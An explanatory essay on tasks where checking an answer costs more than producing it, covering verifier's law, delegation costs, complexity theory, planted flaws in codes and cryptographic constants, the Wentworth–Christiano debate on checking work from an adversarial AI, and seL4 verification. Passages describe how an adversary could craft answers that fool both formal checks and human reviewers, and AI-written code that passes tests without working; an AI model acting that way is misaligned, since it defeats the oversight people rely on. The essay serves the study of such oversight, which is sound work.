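# Tasks where checking an answer costs more than producing it

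## What it means for checking to cost more than producing

For some tasks, checking an answer takes more work than producing it. The AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of a new diet in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. It takes a few seconds to propose that people eat only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether the diet benefits a general population. For many other tasks, checking takes much less work than finding an answer. A hard sudoku can take an hour to solve, while anyone can check a completed grid in a minute or two by confirming that no row, column or box repeats a digit.

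The diet is an inverted task, one where checking an answer costs more than producing it. Producing means making a candidate answer, whether or not it is correct. Checking means establishing whether a given answer is correct, to a stated level of confidence. Security audits of large programs, long reports with many citations, new experimental claims and misinformation are all inverted to some degree. Inverted tasks matter for AI because language models have made candidate answers very easy to produce, while much of the models' training and supervision relies on checking being easy too.

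### Why AI training and oversight rely on cheap checks

Wei calls the usual order "asymmetry of verification", and computing is full of it. John Cook, in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, describes multiplying two 1000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product. Testing a proposed pair takes a split second and finding the pair is practically impossible, which is why encryption on the internet works. (Whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions also has a quick method of solution is the open question of P and NP, and the alignment researcher John Wentworth has objected that verification is not easier than generation in general.)

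In reinforcement learning, a system makes many attempts at a task, an automatic check scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The check runs on every attempt, so its cost matters a great deal. From this Wei draws what he calls verifier's law: how easily developers can train AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five conditions that make a task verifiable:

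- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking one solution takes seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at once;
- the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely;
- the check can rank solutions by how good they are, and does not only pass or fail them.

A sudoku meets the first four. The diet fails the second. It does badly on the third because each candidate diet needs its own group of volunteers, and on the fourth because people in a trial do not eat exactly what they are told to.

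Wei's evidence for the law is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because, as he notes, a benchmark that was hard to verify would have struggled to become popular. The record shows that AI does well on tasks that are easy to check, but it contains few cases that would show how AI does on other tasks.

Human oversight also depends on checking being easier than producing. Cook observes that an unreliable AI system is acceptable if verifying a solution is far easier than generating it, since the user can keep the good answers and discard the rest. On an inverted task the user can still do this, but identifying which answers to discard takes more work than generating them.

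### What counts as a cost, and who pays it

The cost of a check includes labour, money and delay, and one can't always be traded for another. Ten people can check a hundred citations faster than one person can, but a five-year diet trial takes five years however many statisticians work on it. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) present an economic model in which computing power and accumulated knowledge steadily lower the cost of automating a task, while human time and slow feedback keep the cost of verifying the result high. They conclude that the gap between what AI systems can do and what people can afford to verify will widen. They derive this from the model's assumptions and do not measure the gap.

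The producer and the checker are also often different people, so one person can save effort while another does the checking. *AI Debt* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, lists judges, teachers, reviewers, managers and clients among those who end up checking or correcting AI output that its user did not verify.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) show mathematically in *Delegation and Verification under AI* that delegating work to AI can harm an institution even when its workers are neither careless nor biased. A worker in their model chooses whether to delegate a task to AI and how hard to check the output. In their illustrative example, the worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure, while the institution gains 14 or loses 12 and counts only part of the worker's effort against its own payoff. A worker who is poor at spotting errors can then do best by delegating and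 checking little, which can leave the institution worse off than before AI arrived. This could not happen if the worker and the institution had identical stakes. Because the numbers are invented, the model shows that such losses are possible but not how common they are.

### Producing any answer, or a correct one

When someone says that a task is easier to check than to do, "do" can mean producing any answer or producing a correct one. In the sudoku example, filling the empty squares with arbitrary digits takes a minute or so, about as long as checking the grid. Only producing a correct grid is slow. Wei uses both meanings without noting the difference. He describes ordinary cases as easier to verify than to "solve", and inverted ones as taking longer to verify than to "propose".

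Both comparisons are useful, but they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same task. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, reports times for 220 tasks. An expert took 404 minutes on average to do a task unaided. GPT-5 produced a draft in about four and a half minutes, and an expert needed 109 minutes to review one. Reviewing therefore took about 24 times as long as producing the draft, but only about a quarter as long as doing the task unaided. These are inverted tasks by the definition above, but an employer deciding whether to use the drafts would care more about how reviewing compares with doing the task unaided.

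It also follows that a task can become inverted without any change in how hard it is to check. Cheaper drafts are enough.

For some tasks between these extremes, checking the answer nearly repeats the work. Wei mentions adding two 900-digit numbers. Yang (2026), in *LLM’s Verification Problem*, adds two more examples. Properly verifying a translated paragraph means translating it again, and verifying one number retrieved from a particular table in each of a million PDFs means opening each file and finding the table. If the checker can do the task and there is only one right answer, checking takes at most about as much effort as redoing the task. This limit doesn't apply to the diet example, because nobody can work out the right answer at a desk and compare.

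### Universal claims, existence claims and certificates

How hard an answer is to check depends largely on its logical form. An existence claim, such as "this line of code has a vulnerability", is true if at least one case exists, so showing one proves it. A universal claim, such as "this code has no vulnerability", is true only if it holds in every case. One counterexample refutes it, but no single example can prove it. Cook asks how you know whether you have looked hard enough when a problem has no solution.

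A long essay is a universal claim of a sort, since its author implicitly asserts that every statement in it is true. Fact-checkers can stop at the first serious error if all they want is to reject it. To accept it they have to reach the end, so correct answers are often the most expensive ones to check. (The diet fits neither form. Its benefit is an average over many people, which one healthy bison-eater does not prove and one unhealthy one does not refute.)

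Sometimes the producer can supply a certificate, which is extra material that makes the answer easy to check. For example, the claim that 7 is prime is universal, because it means that no whole number from 2 to 6 divides 7. Cook mentions a kind of certificate for primality called a Pratt certificate. One for 7 consists of the number 3 and the prime factors of 6, which are 2 and 3. The checker confirms that 3⁶ leaves remainder 1 on division by 7. The checker then divides the exponent 6 by each of its prime factors and confirms that the resulting powers, 3³ and 3², do not leave remainder 1. They leave 6 and 2. A theorem guarantees that only a prime passes this test. The certificate saves no work for 7, but for a number with hundreds of digits it replaces a search that would take impractically long with a short calculation. Cook gives other examples from optimisation, where a large computer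 can find the best solution along with a certificate of optimality that a phone can verify. Formal proofs and scripts that reproduce a software bug also serve as certificates.

Checkers can also do some of the work in advance. Wei points out that an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and that a good set of test cases spares people from reading code line by line. Preparing the key or the tests takes effort, but the checker can reuse them for every answer that follows. This doesn't help with a new question that is asked only once, because nobody has an answer key for it.

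### When delegation pays

Suppose an answer costs P to produce and C to check, a share s of answers is correct, and the checks are perfect. Each attempt costs P + C. If attempts are independent, it takes 1/s of them on average to get a correct one, so one accepted answer costs

(P + C)/s.

Delegation saves money when the average cost of an accepted answer is less than the cost of doing the work oneself. If producing an answer costs $1 (P), checking it costs $60 (C) and doing the work oneself costs $100, delegation breaks even when 61% of answers are correct. At 50%, an accepted answer costs $61/0.5 = $122, so delegation loses money. At 80%, it costs $61/0.8, or about $76, which is $24 less than doing the work oneself. The break-even share is the same if the user delegates only once and does the work personally after a failure, but the gains and losses are smaller.

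In this example checking costs sixty times as much as producing, but delegation can still be worthwhile. Whether it is depends on s and on how C compares with the cost of doing the work oneself. Where the check repeats the work, as in Yang's translation case, C alone equals that cost, so delegation with a full check loses money even if every answer is right.

Patwardhan and colleagues apply the same formula to their measured times, taking as s the share of drafts that graders preferred to the expert's own. With GPT-5, whose share is 39%, an expert would work 1.39 times faster than unaided, and the work would be 1.63 times cheaper. With GPT-4o, at 12.5%, the speed and cost ratios fall to 0.46 and 0.53, so an expert who insisted on using it would take about twice as long. These shares probably understate how many drafts were acceptable, because graders rated many losing drafts as usable but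 less good than the expert's. OpenAI has since reported 84.9% for a newer model in *Introducing GPT-5.5*, but that figure includes ties and is not comparable with the 39%. Even if every draft were acceptable, 109 minutes of review and a few minutes of drafting would limit the speedup to about 3.6 times.

In *The Futzing Fraction*, the programmer Glyph (2025) independently reached the same rule, with a term for the time spent writing prompts. In his example, a task takes 45 minutes by hand, and each attempt with the tool takes five minutes of prompting, one of waiting and five of checking. The tool roughly halves the time if it succeeds on one attempt in two, barely breaks even at one in four and loses time at one in five. He argues that people underestimate C in practice because they remember the prompt that saved four hours and forget the ten-minute failures before it. He adds that when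 a junior colleague believes a wrong answer, a senior one spends time correcting the mistake. He offers no measurements for this, though the mechanism is plausible.

### When the checks are imperfect

Real checks make two kinds of error, which affect the formula differently. A check that rejects correct answers wastes attempts. Suppose that 80% of answers are correct, as in the profitable case above, but the check accepts only 68% of the correct ones. Each accepted answer then costs 61/(0.8 × 0.68), or about 112 dollars, which turns the gain into a loss.

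The 68% figure is real, but it comes from a somewhat different setting. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed code changes without knowing who or what had written them. They accepted 68% of the 47 human-written changes that the projects had already adopted. Automatic tests can also be too strict. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI notes that programmers often write tests to validate one specific change, so the tests fail other valid solutions.

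Accepting wrong answers is more misleading, because it makes delegation look cheaper. In the earlier case, half the answers are correct and an accepted one costs 122 dollars. If the check also passes a quarter of the wrong answers, it accepts 62.5% of all answers, and the cost per accepted answer falls to 97.60 dollars. Delegation then appears cheaper than doing the work directly for 100 dollars. But one accepted answer in five is wrong, and the apparent saving disappears if fixing each error costs more than 12 dollars.

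More attempts do not make up for a check that accepts wrong answers. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had language models write programs until one passed a benchmark's standard tests, then ran the passing programs through a much larger set of tests. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the first set but failed the second. Even with unlimited retries, some could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a strong model, because retrying does not change the share of wrong programs among those that pass. Retrying against a proof checker does not have this limit, because the checker never accepts an invalid proof. The models in the experiment are old, but the limit comes from the check. METR found a similar gap with later models. After adjusting for inconsistency in project maintainers' decisions, it estimated that maintainers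 would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests, some for poor style and others because the code did not work.

When checks can miss errors, the checker also has to decide how long to keep checking. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats this as a search problem. Suppose an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to deal with if it escapes. The first minute of checking then has about a one-in-five chance of catching an error that is present, and each catch saves 590 minutes. That minute is worth spending only if more than about 0.85% of answers contain an error. Below that rate, skipping the check and accepting the occasional 600-minute loss takes less time on average, at least if the person who skips the check also has to deal with the errors that escape. Lijo notes that the GDPval calculation assumes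 perfect review and so leaves out escaped errors; Patwardhan and colleagues themselves say that it omits the cost of catastrophic mistakes. The user also doesn't know the error rate at the start. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.85%, someone has to check 352 answers of the same kind and find no errors.

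## Mathematical problems that are easy to answer and hard to check

Computer scientists define the work needed to produce or check an answer to a mathematical problem exactly, by how the number of steps an algorithm takes grows with the length n of its input. For an input of 100 symbols, an algorithm that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. A machine doing a billion billion steps a second would take about 40,000 years to finish the second. An algorithm counts as efficient if its number of steps is at most a polynomial in n, such as n² or 5n³.

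### P and NP

P is the class of yes-or-no questions that an efficient algorithm can answer. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that an efficient algorithm can check. If the true answer is "no", nothing may pass the check. For example, suppose the question is whether a salesman can visit 1,000 given cities on a round trip of under 50,000 kilometres. If he can, a suitable route is the certificate, and anyone can add up its distances. Nobody knows an efficient method that always finds such a route when one exists.

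Every question in P is also in NP, since a checker who can answer the question alone doesn't need a certificate. Whether every question in NP is also in P is a famous open problem. In *Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Oded Goldreich asks whether "solving a problem" would still mean anything in a world where solving is not significantly harder than checking. He thinks such a world is impossible, and most of his colleagues agree, but nobody has proved it.

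People often take the belief that P and NP differ as support for a general rule that checking is easier than producing. John Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that it supports much less. NP by definition includes only problems whose answers are easy to check, so the comparison leaves out problems whose answers are hard to check. If P and NP differ, some problems in NP are hard to solve, but nothing follows about problems outside NP. The same kind of selection weakened Wei's evidence from benchmarks.

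The definition also treats "yes" and "no" answers differently. A single example can prove that some route is under 50,000 kilometres, but "no route is under 50,000 kilometres" is a claim about every route, and in general nobody knows a short certificate for it. Questions whose "no" answers have short certificates form the class coNP, which most complexity theorists believe differs from NP. A commenter on Wentworth's post thinks that questions about the safety of a plan often look more like coNP. For example, someone who is shown a plan with no hidden message can't easily confirm that there is none.

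### The halting problem

Wentworth's own example lies outside both classes. It is easy to write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running, because the program can print a single word and stop. But no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts.

No program can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program halts when it runs on its own text. Alan Turing proved a version of this in 1936. The usual argument starts by assuming that such a tester, H, exists. One can then write a program D that runs H on whatever text it receives, loops forever if H outputs "halts", and stops if H outputs "does not halt". When D runs on its own text, it does the opposite of what H outputs, so H is wrong about D and cannot be a perfect tester.

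Several commenters objected to the comparison. No single method can determine whether every program halts, but the producer only has to write one program and can pick an easy one. One commenter pointed out that a program with no loops or recursion always halts, and it is simple to confirm that it has neither. "This program halts" is also an existence claim, since it means that the program stops at some step. A full record of the run is therefore a certificate, though it can be extremely long.

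Goldreich's textbook contains a formal version of Wentworth's point, with the same weakness. He considers search problems, where the task is to find a solution rather than to answer yes or no. The class PF, for "polynomial-time find", contains the search problems that an efficient algorithm can solve. The class PC, for "polynomial-time check", contains those for which an efficient algorithm can check whether a proposed solution is correct. P versus NP is equivalent to the question of whether everything in PC is also in PF. One of the exercises is to find a problem that is in PF but not in PC.

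In one such problem, the question is the text of a program. The answer 1 is always acceptable, and the answer 0 is acceptable only if the program halts. An efficient algorithm can solve this problem by always answering 1, but no algorithm can check every proposed answer, because checking a 0 means solving the halting problem. Goldreich calls such problems unnatural, understandably, since the algorithm that finds answers never gives one that is hard to check.

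A more convincing example needs a producer whose own answers are hard to check. Another commenter suggested numbers that are the product of exactly two primes. Anyone with two large primes can produce such a number with a single multiplication. For someone who has only the product, confirming that it has exactly two prime factors is not known to be much easier than factoring it. This reverses the roles in Cook's encryption example. However, the producer could reveal the two primes as a certificate, since testing whether a number is prime is fast. Checking is therefore harder than producing only while the producer keeps the primes secret.

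### A worked example: random codes

Sometimes the producer has no certificate to keep secret, as with error-correcting codes. An error-correcting code turns a message into a longer string, the codeword, so that the receiver can recover the message even if noise flips some of the bits. If messages have 500 bits and codewords have 1,000, you can make a linear code by writing down a table of 500 rows with 1,000 bits in each. The codeword for a message is the sum of the rows at the positions where the message has a 1, added column by column with 1 + 1 = 0.

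If every two codewords in a code differ in at least 101 places, a received string with up to 50 flipped bits is still closer to the right codeword than to any other. In a linear code, the sum of two codewords is also a codeword, and it has 1s exactly where the two differ. The minimum distance, which is the smallest number of places in which two codewords differ, therefore equals the smallest weight, or number of 1s, of any codeword other than the all-zero one. So the claim to check is that every message except the all-zero one has a codeword of weight at least 101.

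To produce a code, flip a coin for each of the 500,000 bits in the table. A short calculation shows that the claim is then almost certainly true:

- The codeword of any one nonzero message is a sum of random rows, so it is equally likely to be any of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings.
- The number of strings with weight 100 or less is at most 2 to the power 1000 × H(0.1). Here H is the entropy function, H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Since H(0.1) is about 0.469, there are at most 2⁴⁶⁹ such strings.
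- The chance that a particular message has such a light codeword is therefore at most 2⁴⁶⁹/2¹⁰⁰⁰ = 2⁻⁵³¹.
- There are fewer than 2⁵⁰⁰ nonzero messages. The chance that at least one of them has a light codeword is at most the sum of the separate chances (the union bound), which is 2⁵⁰⁰ × 2⁻⁵³¹ = 2⁻³¹, or about one in two billion.

A laptop can fill in the table with coin flips in well under a second. Someone who receives the table without having seen the flips can easily check that the code has a light codeword if given the message that yields it. That message is a certificate, because the checker only has to add up some rows and count the 1s. Checking that the code has no light codeword is harder, because the claim covers nearly 2⁵⁰⁰ messages. Alexander Vardy proved in 1997 that computing the minimum distance of a linear code is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it for all codes unless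 P = NP, which would mean that every problem in NP has an efficient algorithm.

Vardy's theorem is about the hardest codes and leaves open whether random ones are easier, but nobody has a practical method for random codes of this size either. A standard search picks 500 of the 1,000 columns at random. If all the 1s of a light codeword fall in the other 500 columns, routine algebra finds it. For a codeword with 100 ones, the chance of this is about 2⁻¹⁰⁸ per attempt, so at a trillion attempts a second the search would take about ten million years on average. Later refinements shorten the search but don't make it practical.

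The person who flipped the coins can't do the search any faster than anyone else. They know the code is almost certainly good, but the only evidence is an account of how the table was made.

### Random strings and range avoidance

The claim about the code at least has a proof, since one could in principle list every codeword. Random strings are a more extreme case. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program prints it, but most strings of that length have high complexity. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ strings of a million bits and fewer than 2⁹⁹⁹⁹⁸⁰ programs shorter than 999,980 bits, so fewer than one string in a million has a program that short. A million coin flips will therefore almost certainly produce a string with a complexity of at least 999,980 bits.

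In the early 1970s Gregory Chaitin showed that for any consistent system of axioms that includes basic arithmetic, there is a number L such that no proof in the system shows a specific string to have complexity above L. A string's complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. Suppose that such proofs existed for every L. A program could then go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one showing that some string has complexity above L, and print that string. This program's length is a fixed amount plus the few bits needed to write down L. For a large enough L, the program is therefore shorter than L bits, which contradicts the proof that no program so short prints the string. The value of L depends on the axioms and the programming language, but for the usual axioms of mathematics and an ordinary language it is far below a million.

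A string produced by coin flips almost certainly has high complexity, but no certificate of any length can prove that it does. If a string has low complexity, a short program that prints it is a certificate, although the checker may have to wait a very long time for the output.

The range avoidance problem captures what many such examples have in common. Suppose a circuit, meaning a fixed calculation on bits, takes in n bits and outputs more than n bits. There are more possible output strings than inputs, so the circuit never produces some of those strings. The problem is to find one of them. Robert Kleinberg and co-authors introduced it under another name in *Total Functions in the Polynomial Hierarchy* (2021). Oliver Korten then showed in *The Hardest Explicit Construction* (2021) that many long-standing problems of constructing random-like objects reduce to it.

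If the output is 31 bits longer than the input, a randomly chosen string has at most a 2⁻³¹ chance of being wrong, meaning that some input produces it. Checking the string means ruling out all 2ⁿ inputs of length n. A single input that produces the string would refute the answer, but no comparably short certificate is known that confirms a correct answer in general.

The random code fits this pattern because a table with a light codeword has a description shorter than the table itself. The description consists of the message that yields the light codeword (500 bits), the codeword (469 bits, because there are at most 2⁴⁶⁹ candidates), and every row of the table except the first one that the message uses (499 × 1,000 bits). The missing row follows by subtraction. The total is 499,969 bits, which is 31 fewer than the 500,000 in the table and matches the exponent in the probability of 2⁻³¹. A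 circuit that expands these descriptions into tables has every bad table among its outputs, so any table outside its range is a good code.

### How the object was made

The calculation for the random code applies only if the table was chosen at random. An adversary could make a codeword of weight 100 the first row, fill in the other 499 rows at random, and then replace all the rows with random sums of one another in a way that keeps the set of codewords the same. No row would then stand out, and as far as anyone knows, finding the planted codeword would take about as much work as the ten-million-year search. Someone could similarly pass off a million bits from a pseudorandom generator as coin flips, although a short program and a secret starting value would reproduce all of them.

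When a cryptographic standard contains arbitrary-looking constants, it is hard for others to check that the designer didn't choose them to hide a weakness. One solution is to take the constants from a source that leaves the designer little choice. The hash function SHA-256, for example, uses bits from the cube roots of the first 64 primes. Anyone can recompute these bits, and it is hard to see how a designer could have used them to plant a flaw.

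Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the US standards agency NIST adopted in 2006, used two constants of unexplained origin. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson showed in 2007 that whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret number that would let them predict the generator's output. Nobody could tell from the constants whether anyone had done so. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014.

A commenter on Wentworth's post makes a similar point about halting programs. People who know that their program halts have either proved it or followed a process they trust. The commenter argues that a complete answer should include the proof or the history of the process, and that comparing it with a bare program is a mistake. This is good advice when the producer is cooperative, but a history is easy to invent, so the checker also needs a way to confirm it, as the cube roots allow.

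### Rejecting answers that are not obviously right

Wentworth left the application to AI alignment to his commenters, and much of their discussion is about whether people can safely delegate work to AI. In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, his best guess is that he and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano differ because Christiano thinks solutions are generally easy to check, which would make delegation generally workable.

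Christiano's first reply to the halting example is that the client can reject borderline answers. A client who wants a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall might receive one of 6.0000001 inches and need very precise instruments to check it. It is simpler to ask for a taller pile. Similarly, a client who asks for a program that halts might receive one that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic and halts only if it finds one. The client can just send that program back.

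A client can insist on a proof with every answer if some of the answers that have one are good enough. This often works for codes, because algebraic families such as BCH codes have a proven minimum distance. It can still mean giving up a better code, since finding an explicit family of long binary codes as good as random ones is an old and difficult problem. The policy fails altogether for random strings, because Chaitin's theorem means the client would have to reject every string.

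Wentworth replies that rejecting borderline cases offers little protection from an adversary, who looks for answers that will fool both the formal check and the person applying it. A wrong answer may therefore look obviously right. He also doubts that everyday experience shows checking to be easy, because people tend to delegate tasks that are easy to check and rarely need to catch every error. He expects that almost nobody would feel competent to review a paper if missing a problem in it meant a death sentence.

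Christiano responds that nobody would feel competent to write one either if including an error carried the same penalty. He argues that a meaningful chance of catching cheating is enough for delegation. This seems right where the producer has something to lose and the client can survive an occasional failure. But the planted codeword shows that an adversary can sometimes make that chance negligible.

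### Confirming a flaw that someone has found

Christiano agrees that verifying the security of arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software. He says this is because an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while the defender has to search everywhere. But once someone finds a flaw, confirming it is usually easy, and people could use other AI systems to look for flaws. He says a more interesting objection would be a real vulnerability that is very hard to confirm even after someone points it out.

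The codes and the range avoidance problem both fit his description, since a light codeword or a matching input takes almost no time to confirm. Finding the flaw is the difficulty. An AI assistant that wanted to help would still have no practical way to find the planted codeword unless it knew how the adversary had made the table. Christiano's argument therefore gives a good reason to trust reports of flaws, and a weaker one to trust a report that there are none. (Interactive proofs and debate, where the checker can question whoever makes the claim, are attempts to do better.)

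Another commenter similarly asked how people who keep fixing the software problems an AI system points out would know when none remain. The commenter added that even a known bug can be hard to reproduce reliably, which makes real software less tidy than the mathematical examples.

In reply to Christiano's challenge, Wentworth argues that if there were flaws people could not recognise even after someone pointed them out, people would mostly fail to notice such cases. Not having seen any is therefore only weak evidence that they are rare. He cites jury trials, which he considers very unreliable, as indirect evidence. He infers that a lawyer can sometimes point out a real fault in the opposing lawyer's case that an average juror cannot verify. A third commenter was unconvinced, because juries could also be unreliable if courts explain the criteria badly or jurors ignore them.

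Christiano answers that some flaws are harder to recognise than others. Even if some are impossible to recognise, people can look for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm, or that only an expert can confirm. In software, attacking the system also provides an independent test of whether a claimed vulnerability is real. He had looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking programs. Laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out, and he had seen no attacks that took significant expertise or time to recognise.

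Christiano's argument is stronger than Wentworth's for software, because a working attack proves that the code is flawed even if nobody follows the reasoning behind it. The contest entries are short programs written by people, so they provide less evidence about large systems or more capable adversaries. Wentworth's warning is more persuasive where no such demonstration is possible, as with a subtle error in a long policy argument.

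### Choosing the proof system

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, objects to the halting example on different grounds. P and NP are classes of questions, and they don't specify which proof system a checker uses. Suppose an algorithm A finds a proof in some system whenever one exists and otherwise reports that there is none. Kosoy then defines a second system in which every proof is a blank page and the checker runs A on the question. Checking a proof in the second system is no harder than finding one in the first. So if people can choose the proof system, checking never has to be harder than proving. The reverse does not hold if P and NP differ, because some questions then have proofs that are easy to check in a suitable system but hard to find in any system.

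Kosoy's argument is correct, and it is formally related to the earlier point that a checker who can do a task need not do much more work than redoing it would take. But Kosoy compares checking with finding a proof, while Wentworth compares it with making an object that happens to have the right property, which may involve no proof. For the random code, Kosoy's checker would have to run an algorithm that establishes the minimum distance from scratch, whereas the producer only flipped 500,000 coins.

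## Proving and reviewing software, from the seL4 kernel to AI-written code

The claim that a program always behaves as intended is universal, like the claim that a code has no light codeword. It covers every situation that can arise, and even a small program has more of these than anyone could test. Unlike the random code, a program can have a certificate if someone does the work of writing one. The best-documented example is seL4, an operating-system kernel. An Australian research team finished a machine-checked proof of its correctness in 2009, after spending 2.2 person-years on the kernel and about 20 on the proof.

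A kernel is the part of an operating system with unrestricted access to the hardware, so one bug in it can undermine everything else on the computer. seL4 is a microkernel, meaning its designers kept it as small as they could and left jobs such as controlling devices to ordinary programs. It has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly.

### How the proof works

Formal verification compares a program with a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program should do. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, describe the kernel at three levels of detail. The scheduler, which decides what the processor works on next, shows the difference:

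- The abstract specification lets the scheduler pick any task that is ready to run, or none.
- The executable specification fixes a method. Each task has a priority, and the scheduler searches one queue per priority, starting with the highest.
- The C code carries out this method with arrays and pointers, and is what runs on the machine.

The team then proved that each level refines the one above it, meaning that it never does anything the level above forbids. For the C code, they defined a relation that matches states of the program with states of the specification. They had to show that, from any pair of matching states, every step the program could take has a corresponding step in the specification that leads to another matching pair. If the two start in matching states, they stay matched however long the system runs. User programs can do anything in this model, so the result also covers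 malicious ones.

Most of the work went into proving invariants, which are facts that must hold before and after every kernel operation. For example, the kernel keeps some of its data in lists where each entry points to both of its neighbours, and one invariant is that all the backward pointers are correct. Proving this requires checking the whole kernel, not just the functions that edit lists, because a stray write anywhere could corrupt a pointer. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 invariants, which took about 80% of the effort in the step from the abstract to the executable specification.

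People wrote the proof as a script for Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks that every step follows. The script was 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for every line of C. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, puts its length at about 3,500 printed pages.

### Writing the proof and running the check

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports 20.5 person-years of proof work on seL4. Of these, 9 went into general tools and libraries, 0.5 into the specifications, and 11 into proofs about seL4 itself. The total is about nine times the effort of writing the kernel, and the seL4 proofs alone took five times that effort. The team expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take six person-years, still nearly three times the effort of writing the code.

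Running the finished proof through the checker takes very little time by comparison. Gerwin Klein (2016) estimated on the project's mailing list that a quad-core desktop processor can check all the proofs in about six hours. At 1,800 working hours a year, 20.5 person-years is about 37,000 hours, or roughly 6,000 times as long. This ratio understates the difference, because the six hours also covers many proofs the team added later. The proofs and specifications already came to 480,000 lines in 2014.

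Someone who receives seL4 with its proof can check the proof overnight. The team had to write that proof first, so establishing that the kernel was correct took them far more work than producing it.

The proof looks cheaper next to other ways of reaching high confidence. Klein and colleagues calculate that code and proof together cost 362 dollars per line. An industry rule of thumb puts certification at the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international security standard, at 1,000 dollars per line, even though that level requires less than a full proof. (Their 2009 paper gave 10,000 dollars, a typing error they later corrected.) The comparison is rough and favours their own method, but it shows how much the cost of checking depends on the level of confidence someone wants.

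The proof also found 144 defects in the C code that ordinary use had missed. Before the team began proving the code in earnest, student projects and work on a version for another type of processor had uncovered 16. Most of the 144 were typing errors, misreadings of the specification or places where someone had forgotten to update the code. Simple mistakes like these were often enough to crash the kernel or create a security vulnerability.

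### What the proof leaves out

In 2009 the proof covered 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C. The team assumed that the other 1,200 lines, which start the system up, were correct, as were the compiler, the assembly code, the management of the processor's caches and the hardware. Another two person-years of work produced a largely automatic proof that the compiled program matches the C code, so by 2014 the team no longer had to trust the compiler, though the other assumptions remained.

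No proof of this kind can show that the specification describes what people want. Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and a proof assistant will accept a proof that it does. Klein and colleagues acknowledged in 2009 that a cynic could say they had shown only that the code has the same bugs as its specification. They replied that, written in the same notation, the abstract specification is a third the size of the C code and uses simpler concepts, so people can reason about it faster.

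The team's later work on security shows that this gap matters. While trying to prove that seL4 can keep programs in separate partitions from passing information to one another, they found many channels through which information could leak. Some of these surprised people who had worked on the kernel for years. The code had matched its specification, but the specification did not rule the channels out. The team changed the scheduler to remove one channel and dealt with others by restricting how users may configure the system. This work took about 41 person-months, much less than proving the same property directly about the C code would have taken.

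### Proving the code again after a change

A proof applies to one version of a program. Whenever someone changes seL4's code, the checker runs automatically and identifies which parts of the proof no longer hold, and people then have to repair them. The effort required varies widely, as the examples from Klein and colleagues show.

| Change to seL4 | Effort to make it | Effort to prove it again |
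|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | about 1 day | 2–3 days |
| New system call that combines existing ones | 1 day | less than a week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | several months | 1.5–2 years |
| Single-use permissions to reply to a message | not given | about 1 year |

The last change affected less than 5% of the code, but verifying it took 17% as much effort as the original proof. The kernel had always placed tight conditions on creating and deleting permissions, and now it had to create and delete them while passing a message. Several invariants were false under the new design, so the team had to replace them and prove the replacements for the whole kernel. The number of lines in a change is therefore a poor guide to the effort of checking it.

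A proof also saves some maintenance. Klein and colleagues note that after verification they no longer had to fix implementation bugs in the proven code, which is otherwise a common reason to change software. In one case, knowing the invariants let them reduce a 20-line optimisation to one line.

### AI-written proofs

Isabelle automatically accepts or rejects each step of a proof, so writing proofs about software meets most of Wei's conditions for a task that AI can learn. The system in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) combines a language model with older proof tools. The model suggests the next step, and the other tools repair steps that Isabelle rejects, rank the partial proofs and try to prove the remaining goals when the search stalls. On a benchmark of theorems from the seL4 project, the system proved up to 77.6%, far more than Sledgehammer,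 a widely used automatic tool for Isabelle, proved on its own.

If every theorem had taken the same effort, automating 77.6% of them would reduce the eleven person-years of seL4 proofs to about two and a half, close to the 2.2 that the kernel took. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because the theorems that the system failed to prove are likely to be the harder ones. The benchmark also supplies each theorem ready to prove, whereas the seL4 team had to work out which invariants they needed. And because the seL4 proofs are public, a language model's training data may include some of them.

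*Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, by a verification expert at the software company Galois, reports that the general-purpose coding agent Claude Code can complete many complex proof steps on its own. The expert still had to guide the work as a whole. A subscription cost between 20 and about 100 dollars a month, so the expert's time was probably the main expense.

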